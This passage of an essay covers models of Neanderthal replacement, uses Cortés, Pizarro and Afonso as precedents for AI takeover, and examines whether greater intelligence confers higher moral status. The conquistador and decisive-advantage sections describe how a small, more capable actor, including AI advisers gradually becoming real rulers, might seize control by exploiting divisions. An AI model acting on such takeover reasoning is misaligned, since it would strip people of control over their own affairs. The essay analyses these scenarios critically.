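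Suppose an area can feed 100 Neanderthals, or 125 modern humans with better tools. If b is 0.9, each modern human uses up as much of the Neanderthals' food as 0.9 Neanderthals would. Together the modern humans use up enough for about 112 Neanderthals, so the Neanderthals die out. If b is 0.7, they use up enough for only about 88, and about 25 Neanderthals can survive beside 108 modern humans. The switch from coexistence to extinction comes at b = 100/125, or 0.8.

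The smallest sufficient lead therefore depends on how similarly the two species live. At an overlap of 0.95, modern humans need a density only about 5 per cent higher than the Neanderthals' to replace them, but at 0.5 they need twice the density, so a modest advantage is enough only when the overlap is high. Popular Archaeology, reporting on the 2016 model, likewise says the cultural advantage had to be "sufficiently large".

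The 25 per cent in the example is close to a recent estimate. Researchers at the University of Cantabria simulated Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, and their results suggest that modern humans could live at densities about 25 per cent higher than Neanderthals could, according to Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026). The researchers did not measure b, so the match doesn't show that the Neanderthals were past the point of extinction.

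### Replacement without an advantage

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, modelled the replacement without giving modern humans any advantage. At each step, a randomly chosen band of hunter-gatherers dies out, and a copy of another band takes its territory. The new band usually comes from the same continent, but occasionally from Africa. Modern humans can return after dying out in Europe, but Neanderthals cannot, because none live in Africa. Replacement is therefore certain eventually, even if there are few migrants.

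If bands migrate in both directions, the species with the larger homeland is more likely to replace the other, and its odds of doing so rise roughly with the square of the ratio between the two populations. With twice as many bands in Africa as in Europe, modern humans would replace Neanderthals about four times out of five. Kolodny and Feldman add that Neanderthals would probably have lost even with a small advantage of their own, but take no position on whether modern humans were more intelligent.

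Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, doubt that chance alone was enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals. They modelled a line of 100 bands, with Neanderthals on one side and modern humans on the other. When a band on the border died out, its two neighbours competed for the site, and modern humans won with a fixed probability. The table gives modern humans' probability of eventually taking every site, calculated with the standard random-walk formula.

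| Chance of winning each contested site | Modern humans start with 50 of 100 bands | Modern humans start with 10 of 100 bands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 51% | 88% | 34% |
| 52% | 98% | 55% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 87% |

A species that wins 52 contests in every 100 almost always takes the whole continent, and it is a slight favourite even when it starts with a tenth of the bands. The same edge matters more in a larger population. With 500 bands on each side, winning 50.1 per cent of contests gives a species the same chance of taking the continent as winning 51 per cent with 50 bands on each side.

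Shultz and colleagues also argue that chance would have been too slow. In their simulation, a replacement without any advantage could happen within 10,000 years only if the average band lasted no more than about four years, too short for its children to grow up. With a 55 to 45 advantage, bands could last about 20 years. Modern humans also replaced other archaic humans in Africa and Asia. If each of the three contests had been a coin toss, modern humans would have had a one in eight chance of winning them all.

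They call one-way migration a hidden advantage because something must explain why one species could move into the other's territory but not the reverse. This argument may be right about migration, but it is less convincing about population size, because a larger or warmer continent can support more people without their being better at anything. On timing, Kolodny and Feldman found that their model could fit an overlap of 12,000 years under most plausible assumptions about how often territories changed hands, so the two teams disagree partly about those assumptions.

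Even if Shultz and colleagues are right that modern humans had an edge, their model can't show what it was. "Fitness" in the model covers anything that helps a band take over a site, including resistance to disease, a wider diet or a higher birth rate. They point out that a small advantage could consist of hundreds of tiny differences and leave no archaeological trace.

In more recent work, contact between groups is a major factor in Neanderthal extinction. In the Cantabria simulations, Neanderthals survived 98 per cent of the time if modern humans remained few, even when the climate worsened, according to Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026). As modern humans spread, they occupied land that Neanderthals could otherwise have resettled after a bad period. Neanderthal groups that kept in touch with one another lasted longer than isolated ones.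 The preprint, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, reports that modern humans did not need a selective advantage to raise the Neanderthals' risk of extinction.

The anthropologist Ariane Burke and her team found that the areas of Europe best suited to modern humans were better connected than those best suited to Neanderthals. Burke told ScienceAlert that such networks are a safety net, because groups can share news of migrating animals and use one another's territory in a crisis. A band in such a network could survive a drought that killed an equally intelligent but isolated band.

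Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* that the Neanderthal population was so small that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck could have ended it even without competition from modern humans. DNA from 27 more Neanderthals, found in Belgium and France, counts against inbreeding as a cause. Comănescu (2026) reports in *Misterul dispariției omului de Neanderthal* that late Neanderthals there showed very few signs of it.

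The Neanderthals may also have merged into the larger population. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) calculates that repeated small immigrations and interbreeding could have replaced nearly all their genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. If that happened, they could have disappeared as a distinct people without anyone dominating them.

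These models show that we can't infer a difference in intelligence from the fact that one species replaced the other. Slightly better tools, a larger homeland or closer ties between bands could each have had the same result. The models can't establish that the two species were equally intelligent, which archaeologists still dispute.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

European conquests are a cleaner test in one respect, because we needn't assume that the conquerors were born more intelligent than the people they conquered. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three of them in *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to answer the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

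Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with about a thousandth as many soldiers as the Aztec capital had, and brought down the Aztec Empire. Francisco Pizarro kidnapped the Inca emperor and then conquered Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade. His opponents had comparable technology and usually outnumbered him.

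Kokotajlo doubts that equipment explains all this. He thinks that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his weapons and then left, they would not have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better. In his view, the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for about a century. On this account, the decisive difference was in knowledge, which the Aztecs and Incas could have acquired with more time.

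Critics replied that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. They cited books by the historian Alfred Crosby, the geographer Jared Diamond and the journalist Charles Mann, who describe how smallpox, measles and other infections from Europe devastated peoples with no immunity. In Peru an epidemic probably killed the emperor before Pizarro's conquest, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession.

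Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso. He also argued that even if disease had cut the American empires' strength by 90 per cent, the invaders would still have been vastly outnumbered. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against Cortés, for example, would have become 100 to 1. But a society that loses most of its people may lose a far larger share of its power, because its commanders die and its army stops following orders. After reading several histories, Kokotajlo said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

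Local allies are a bigger problem for any comparison of headcounts. By Kokotajlo's own account, native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Many came from peoples with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so the war was far less lopsided than 500 men against an empire. Robert Clive similarly won control of Bengal for the British East India Company in 1757 after persuading the ruler's own commander to change sides.

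Kokotajlo treats the alliances as support for his argument, since a small force that can recruit its enemy's enemies doesn't need much strength of its own. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers gradually becoming the real rulers. That route from ability to authority would depend on divisions the newcomer can exploit. It would also require skill at persuasion and planning in a real conflict, which success at mathematics or programming doesn't establish.

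He also chose three conquerors who succeeded, while many adventurers who failed have been forgotten. He replies that three such victories by men from one small region, within a few decades, are unlikely to be luck. The victories do suggest that the Spanish and Portuguese shared some advantage, but we can't tell from them how often a force with that advantage would win.

### When a small lead becomes decisive

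In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a highly capable AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to bring complete control of the world. His answer depends on how far ahead the project is in time and how quickly AI improves once it nears human ability. If that improvement takes decades, several rivals will probably go through it together. If it takes days, a project with a lead of a few months may finish before anyone else begins.

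The same lead in months produces a larger gap in METR's time horizons when progress is faster. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a company three months behind the leader has a horizon 56 per cent as long as the leader's. If horizons ever doubled every week, three months would be 13 doublings, and the leader's horizon would be about 8,000 times as long as the other company's.

A lead can also grow if the leader reinvests it. A company might use its AI to improve the next version, or spend the income from it on more computers. In Gilpin and colleagues' model, better tools similarly allowed modern humans to increase their population, and the larger population then developed better tools. Cortés also reinvested his gains when he sent his new subjects to fight neighbouring peoples. Rivals reduce a lead when they copy what produced it.

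Suppose a company is ten months ahead. Each year, reinvestment increases its lead by 50 per cent, and then copying removes 30 per cent of the result. The lead is multiplied by 1.05 (1.5 × 0.7) each year and reaches about 16 months after ten years. If copying removes 40 per cent instead, the lead is multiplied by 0.9 each year and shrinks to about three and a half months. Whether the lead grows depends on whether reinvestment adds more than copying removes, and the size of the original lead affects only how long it takes to reach a given size. Two companies with almost identical systems could therefore end up far apart, but so could two companies of equal ability if one were better at keeping secrets.

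How well rivals can copy is often the hardest part to judge. *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016) raises the question of why Neanderthals would not have copied modern humans' better tools, and Wakano and colleagues leave such copying out of their model. Japan was far behind in military technology when American warships arrived in 1853, but it escaped conquest by adopting Western industry and weapons within a few decades. The Aztecs had only about two years to adapt before the Spanish conquered them. An AI company's rivals can hire its staff and study its products, although they may still lack the computers to build an equal system. Reinvestment is also limited, because experiments and construction take time even when the planning is instant.

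Even a large lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had built with help from spies. The United States did not conquer the world in those four years. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders would have had to be willing to use them for conquest.

Rivals can also pool their resources. Three companies that each have 90 per cent as much as the leader have 2.7 times as much together. Cortés benefited from an alliance of this kind against the Aztecs, the strongest power in Mexico, and a company or country slightly ahead in AI could likewise lose to an alliance of weaker rivals.

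## Whether rank should decide protection, and whether it does

A group that dominates another can still choose to protect it, as people now protect mountain gorillas. Many people think the protection a being deserves depends on how intelligent it is. If so, a being slightly more intelligent than humans might deserve slightly more protection than humans do, or even much more.

The moral question of whether intelligence should decide protection can have a different answer from the factual question of whether it does, in law and in ordinary judgement, because laws can be unjust and people often don't act on principles they accept.

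Thomas Jefferson answered the moral question in February 1809, days before he left the American presidency. The French bishop Henri Grégoire had sent him a book about the achievements of Black writers. In his reply, published as *From Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, Jefferson wrote of Black people that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's greater understanding did not make Newton "lord of the person or property of others".

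Jefferson did not live by this principle, since he held hundreds of people in slavery. Eight months after stating it, in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, he rejected Grégoire's view that race has no bearing on intelligence. The principle is that rights do not follow from talent and that greater understanding gives no one authority over others, so it does not depend on who was right about race and intelligence. But Jefferson was writing about people, and his remark leaves open whether a rat has rights, or whether a being far more intelligent than Newton would have more rights than people do.

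### Equal interests and degrees of status

In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old human baby, and argued that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer built his book *Animal Liberation* (1975) on the same idea. Singer holds that a pain of a given strength and length is equally bad whoever feels it. Felicitas Selter, reviewing a book that rejects this position, summarizes it as the view that like interests deserve equal consideration. Huub Brouwer and Willem van der Deijl call it unitarianism.

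Intelligence can still matter to a unitarian when it changes what a being stands to suffer or lose. A person, unlike a dog, may dread an operation for weeks beforehand, but a dog can't be told that the pain will soon stop. Suppose a person and a dog are on a sinking boat that can hold only one of them. The person would lose 40 years of life worth 10 units of well-being each, or 400 units, and the dog would lose eight years worth 4 units each, or 32 units. A unitarian should therefore save the person, without giving people any higher moral status.

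Kagan (2016), in the lectures *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (published as a book in 2019), defends a graded view instead, in which animals differ from people, and from one another, in how much their lives, pains and rights count. If each unit of the dog's well-being counts for 0.3 of a person's, the dog's loss falls from 32 to 9.6, and the person's loss becomes about 42 times as important as the dog's, up from about 12. Critics can object that this counts the person's mental abilities twice, once because they make life richer and again because they give each unit of well-being more weight.

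One of Kagan's arguments for the extra weight starts from the view, which many people hold, that the worst off have the strongest claim to help. A mouse's life contains far less good than almost any human life, so if mice had equal status, they would come ahead of nearly every person in need. Brouwer and van der Deijl reject two central premises in Kagan's case for a hierarchy. A unitarian could also reply that helping the worst off first makes most sense for beings who could have had much better lives, which isn't true of a healthy mouse.

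In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls based equality among people on what he called a range property. Being inside a circle is an example, because points near the centre and points near the edge are all equally inside. For Rawls, the relevant property is the capacity to have a plan of life and a sense of justice. Anyone who has this capacity to a minimum degree is owed equal justice, and having more of it brings no greater claim.

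The table compares a view like Rawls's with a strictly proportional one, using an invented scale of ability. Standing is how much a being's interests count.

| Ability | Standing with a threshold at 50 | Standing in proportion to ability |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 101 | 1 | 1.01 |

If standing depends on a threshold, a two-point gain multiplies a being's standing by ten when it starts at 49, because it crosses the threshold, and changes nothing when it starts at 99. On the proportional view, the same gain adds 0.02 to its standing in both cases.

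The proportional view also needs a better scale than anyone has. A threshold needs only an ordinal scale, because it depends only on which side of the line a being is on, whereas proportional standing needs meaningful distances and a meaningful zero. For the imaginary researchers Ana and Dev, a strictly proportional view would make Dev's life count eight times as much as Ana's when measured in one unit and only 15 per cent more in another, though the choice of unit has no moral significance.

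Kagan avoids some of this difficulty by suggesting that, in practice, we should recognise only a few broad levels of status, with people sharing a single level. This protects equality among people, but it brings back thresholds and the problem that beings just above and just below a threshold differ very little.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* responds to that problem by making the step at the threshold moderate, so that large differences in status come from a being's distance from the threshold. A being at 51 would count somewhat more than one at 49, while a being at 99 would count much more than either. But people also differ in this distance, so the paper concludes that no principled view can combine the equality of persons with their superiority over animals.

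The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2014) found a similar dilemma in theories that base human equality on rationality, since some people are more rational than others. Such theories can accept some differences in moral status while keeping people equal in another respect. Or they can treat differences in rationality above a threshold like differences in natural talent, which give nobody higher status but may be a reason to redistribute resources. Christiano found neither option entirely satisfactory but leaned towards the second.

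The second option fits Jefferson's principle better, and a line can be justified even if its exact position is arbitrary. A voting age may be reasonable even though few people think anyone becomes much wiser on their eighteenth birthday. But nearly everyone too young to vote will later be old enough, whereas a being just below a threshold for moral status may stay there for life, so it is much more important to have a good reason for where that threshold lies.

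### Status above the human level

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhancing people's minds would not give them higher moral status. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) sets out Buchanan's reasoning. Buchanan assumes that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. On the account he favours, the main characteristic is the capacity for practical reasoning, or for holding others accountable and being accountable to them. A sheep that gained this capacity would become a person, but a person who became much better at reasoning would just be an enhanced person.

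Buchanan adds that persons are already inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the greater benefit of others, and that it is hard to see what status could be higher. He also points out that nobody has described what would qualify a being for a higher status. He allows that this may reflect a failure of imagination, but he finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing until someone describes it.

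In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, Jeff McMahan (2009) responds to the point about inviolability by denying that inviolability is absolute. Most people think it is permissible to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save enough others. Suppose the number is a thousand. McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. He finds it plausible that saving 900 of them could justify killing one ordinary person, while killing one of them might be justified only by saving 2,000 ordinary people.

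McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere increases in existing abilities. Most people think they rank above animals because they have something different in kind, such as self-consciousness or the ability to act for reasons, rather than more of something animals also have. But those abilities emerged as evolution improved simpler ones, so further improvements might also produce something new. One of McMahan's examples is a being that could feel another's experiences directly while reflecting on them from its own point of view. If empathy matters to moral agency, this ability might matter even more.

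Agar answers Buchanan using a distinction the philosopher Thomas Douglas draws between two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in ability raises a being's status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference, but a very large one could. Agar compares weak thresholds to the levels at a language school. Small differences in how much Spanish the intermediate students know don't change which class they are in, but there is still an advanced class above them.

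All the variation among people could likewise be too small to matter. The equality of people today is therefore no evidence that a much more capable being would be their equal, since a strong threshold and a weak one would both make all people equal. A higher status for such a being is hard to rule out, though that doesn't make it likely.

Agar goes further and argues that higher statuses probably exist. He reasons that if a higher status requires some mental ability, those who lack the ability should expect to be unable to describe it. Anyone who truly understood the required way of thinking could do it, at least badly, and would already qualify. He suggests deferring to more capable minds on the matter, as a moderately good mathematics student defers to a better one.

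The comparison with mathematics is weak, because a student can often check a better mathematician's proof one step at a time. Nobody could check a claim about a status whose basis they can't understand, and the beings who made the claim would benefit if others believed it. People also have an interest in denying that such a status exists. McMahan finds the idea of a single threshold, with humans above it and nothing higher, "too congenial to be true". Its convenience is a good reason to examine the idea carefully, but doesn't show that it is false.

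None of these philosophers gives a higher status to a being only slightly more intelligent than the ablest human. Buchanan rules it out, McMahan's supra-persons are immensely more capable than people, and moderate improvements by definition don't raise status under a weak threshold. Only a finely graded view would give such a being a higher status, and the difference would be slight.

A more capable being might have stronger claims even without higher moral status. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel notes that people don't deserve more consideration for feeling more joy and sorrow, or for being more rational or creative. Plausibly, a being needs only to reach a certain level to have full moral status. But a being with a vastly richer life could still have more at stake in a particular choice, just as the person on the sinking boat had more to lose than the dog.

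Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom apply this to digital minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They call minds "super-beneficiaries" if they would gain far more well-being than people from the same resources, perhaps because they needed less to stay alive or felt pleasure more intensely. Such a mind wouldn't have to be more intelligent than a person. If everyone's well-being counted equally, almost all resources might go to these minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people and digital minds could still both do well. If digital minds made the economy enormously larger, people could be very rich with 0.01 per cent of its resources, and the digital minds would lose almost nothing by leaving them that share.

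Jefferson's point about authority would apply to supra-persons as much as to Newton. In McMahan's example, their higher status protects them more strongly against being sacrificed but does not entitle them to govern anyone. Their status would still be bad for ordinary people, whose lives could be sacrificed to save fewer others than before. Douglas argues that this need not make the overall distribution of protection worse, because the supra-persons' gain also counts. Agar concludes that people should avoid creating such beings, because their needs would take precedence over human needs and nobody has a duty to create them.

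### If humans outrank animals by intellect

Anyone who ranks humans above animals because of intellect also has to explain the status of people with very severe cognitive disabilities. In McMahan's example, most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but almost nobody would accept killing a human being for this purpose, even one with lower mental abilities than the chimpanzee. These two beliefs conflict if intellect decides who may be sacrificed.

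The comparison is painful for many disabled people and their families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that some critics find it unnecessary and offensive. McMahan acknowledges a real danger that raising the question could lead to disabled people being treated worse. He explains that the philosophers who introduced the comparison took it as fixed that disabled people are inviolable, and used this to criticise how animals are treated. He thinks nobody has answered their challenge satisfactorily.

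One possible answer is that all humans share a moral status because they belong to the same species, whatever their abilities. This protects disabled people, but it gives up the claim that intellect places humans above animals. It also wouldn't guarantee that humans keep the highest status, since supra-persons might differ enough genetically to form a new species. McMahan thinks it would be odd if we needed a biologist to determine their moral status.

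Another answer is that status depends on what is typical of a being's species. Humans typically reason and make moral judgements, so a human who can't has the same status as one who can. But it is unclear why the abilities of others should decide how much an individual counts. If one chimpanzee learned to talk, plan and tell right from wrong, it would still have the status of an ordinary chimpanzee on this view. And if supra-persons formed a species, their typical member would have a better claim than the typical human.

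A reader of Schwitzgebel's post rejected the idea of ranking, citing the religious belief that people have dignity because God made them in his image. On that view, dignity doesn't come in amounts. This avoids the problem for those who share the belief, but it doesn't help someone who wants to justify human status by intellect.

Unitarians also avoid the conflict, because they don't base status on intellect. They hold that a disabled person's pain counts as much as anyone's, and so does a chimpanzee's. But their view would require people to give up many of the ways they now use animals. Anyone who grades status by intellect has to accept that some people count for less than others, and that a newcomer with a great enough intellect might count for more than anyone alive.

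### What the law protects

Laws on animal experiments give the most protection to the animals most like humans. The European Union's 2010 directive on such experiments forbids research on great apes except in very rare cases, such as preserving the species or responding to a dangerous disease. Its preamble justifies this on the grounds that great apes are the species closest to humans and have the most advanced social and behavioural skills. Other primates get less protection than great apes but more than most other animals. The directive is therefore close to Kagan's suggestion of a few broad levels.

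In the United States, an expert committee concluded in 2011 that most research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It noted that their closeness to humans made them especially useful for some experiments, but also meant that using them required a stronger justification. The National Institutes of Health decided in 2013 to retire most of its research chimpanzees, and in 2015 to retire the remaining 50. The agency might have retired them less readily if it had still needed them.

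Both reasons in the European directive's preamble favour great apes, so their protection doesn't show whether lawmakers care more about relatedness or ability. Octopuses are a better test, since their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago. The directive also covers them, along with squid and cuttlefish, because of scientific evidence that they can feel pain. California, which banned octopus farming in 2024, cited both their intelligence and their capacity to suffer.

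Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 comes closest to Bentham's test. It covers all non-human vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses and squid, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. Before Parliament passed it, a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed more than 300 studies of these invertebrates. The team looked for signs such as pain receptors, responses that change after a painkiller, and a willingness to accept some harm in return for a reward. It also counted certain kinds of learning, but only as evidence that an animal can feel. The Act treats octopuses and crabs alike, although octopuses are much better at solving problems.

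However, the Act gives only weak protection. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy, and ministers have to respond to its reports in Parliament. The Act doesn't ban boiling crabs alive. The European rule on great apes covers far fewer animals but prevents nearly all experiments on them.

Campaigners have relied directly on animals' intelligence in court. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation, has asked judges to free chimpanzees and elephants using habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. It submitted statements from scientists about the animals' memory, planning and self-awareness. One of its clients was Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had touched a mark on her head after seeing it in a mirror, a common test of self-recognition.

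New York's highest court ruled against Happy, an elephant, in 2022 by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve good care, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled the same way on five zoo elephants in January 2025, and a Michigan appeals court did so later that year in a case about seven chimpanzees. Without disputing the animals' abilities, these judges ruled that no level of ability would make an elephant or a chimpanzee a legal person.

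In an earlier case, in 2014, a New York court came closer to applying a test of ability. It denied legal personhood to a chimpanzee named Tommy because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. In 2018 Eugene Fahey, a judge on the state's highest court, pointed out that human infants and people in comas can't bear duties either, yet nobody doubts that they can seek habeas corpus. McMahan describes the same consistency problem, and the courts have mostly avoided it by relying on species rather than ability.

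Some courts elsewhere have gone further. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo. She then moved to a sanctuary in Brazil. Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled in 2022, in a case about a woolly monkey named Estrellita, that individual animals can have rights under the country's constitutional rights of nature. That ruling doesn't require an animal to rank high in intelligence, so it could cover many animals that aren't considered intelligent.

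Usefulness to people can also outweigh both intelligence and sentience. Laboratories use very large numbers of rats and mice, which can suffer, but the main American law on the treatment of research animals excludes those bred for experiments. The law also generally excludes farm animals raised for food.

### Choosing whom to save

Experiments on moral judgement can separate factors that nearly always go together in real life. Across two studies with 622 participants, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whether to save humans or varying numbers of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. The children often saved several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They valued pigs less than dogs, but most still saved ten pigs over one human.

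Adults may favour humans over animals because humans are more intelligent or simply because they are human. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The moral standing of animals*, found that people valued some species less than others even after the analysis accounted for beliefs about intelligence and sentience. That approach depends on measuring those beliefs well, so a more direct test is to tell people that a human and an animal have equal minds.

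Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, ran a series of experiments with American participants recruited online. In one, 253 people chose which of two patients should get a life-saving medicine. Each patient was a human or a chimpanzee, with the mental capacities of an animal, those of a typical human, or higher ones. The participants first read about research on enhancing minds, to make the idea of a highly intelligent chimpanzee less strange.

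| Patient with the greater mental capacity | Favoured the human | Thought either choice equally right | Favoured the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Neither | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Chimpanzee | 53% | 18% | 29% |

The share of people favouring the human fell by 32 percentage points when the chimpanzee, rather than the human, had the greater capacity. But species mattered more than intelligence, since people who favoured the human still outnumbered those who favoured the chimpanzee by nearly two to one.

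An earlier experiment with 250 people used more realistic cases, in which cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees had the same abilities. Two-thirds saved a human with lower capacity over a chimpanzee with higher capacity, and 14 per cent did the opposite. Caviola and colleagues had excluded anyone who rated the chimpanzees' minds lower than those of equally capable humans, so disbelief in the chimpanzees' abilities is unlikely to explain the result. Some participants may still have imagined differences that the descriptions didn't mention.

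Participants also applied a double standard. When choosing between two chimpanzees in that experiment, 48 per cent favoured the one with the higher capacity, and nearly everyone else thought both choices equally right. When choosing between two humans, 32 per cent favoured the more capable one. Rawls's view of equality was therefore the most popular for humans, but a large minority departed from it.

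That minority became a slight majority, 51 per cent, in the experiment that included above-human minds. This figure comes from each person's average over three choices, so it may include people who favoured the more capable human in only one of them. All the choices involved large differences in capacity, such as a typical human against one with an animal's abilities, so we can't infer from them what people would think of a slight difference near the top.

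In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues tested whether people decide whom to help by the abilities typical of a species. They asked 559 people to choose between helping humans and helping Atlans, an imaginary extraterrestrial species. Some participants read that Atlans typically have minds like humans', and others that Atlans typically have much simpler ones. The individuals needing help could be exceptions to their species. Participants favoured the humans 55 per cent of the time when typical Atlans had humanlike minds and 60 per cent when they had simpler ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

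A third group chose between humans and monkeys with the same range of abilities, and favoured the humans 85 per cent of the time. Monkeys, unlike extraterrestrials, are related to humans, so people weren't simply favouring closer relatives. When an advanced Atlan and a human with basic abilities needed help at the same time, the average answer was to flip a coin. A newcomer from outside the animal kingdom might therefore get more sympathy than an equally intelligent monkey, at least in an imaginary case where participants had nothing to lose.

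Later experiments in the same series asked participants whom a chimpanzee or other non-human should save. Many thought every individual should put its own species first. If they are right, a supra-person would have as much reason to save its own kind as humans have to save theirs. Some participants instead thought humans had greater value no matter who was choosing.

People's own habits also affect how much weight they give to intelligence. Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan (2016) told participants that certain animals were highly intelligent. This raised participants' moral concern for tapirs, which Western participants don't eat, and for an invented animal, but had much less effect on their concern for pigs. Piazza and Loughnan concluded that people generally treat intelligence as important to an animal's moral standing, but disregard it when it is inconvenient.

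The Vegan Society's *Is speciesism inevitable?* describes a study supporting the idea that children are less inclined than adults to value animals for what they offer people. Heather Henseler Kozachenko, one of Piazza's students, asked children aged 6 to 11 to decide the order in which to save 19 animals, including a human. The children also rated each animal's intelligence, its ability to feel pain and how good its meat would taste.

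Attachment to particular animals can shape the law in the same way. In January 2024 South Korea's parliament voted to ban the breeding and slaughter of dogs for meat from 2027, after dogs had become popular pets there. The ban doesn't cover pigs, although pigs do well on many of the same tests of learning and memory as dogs.
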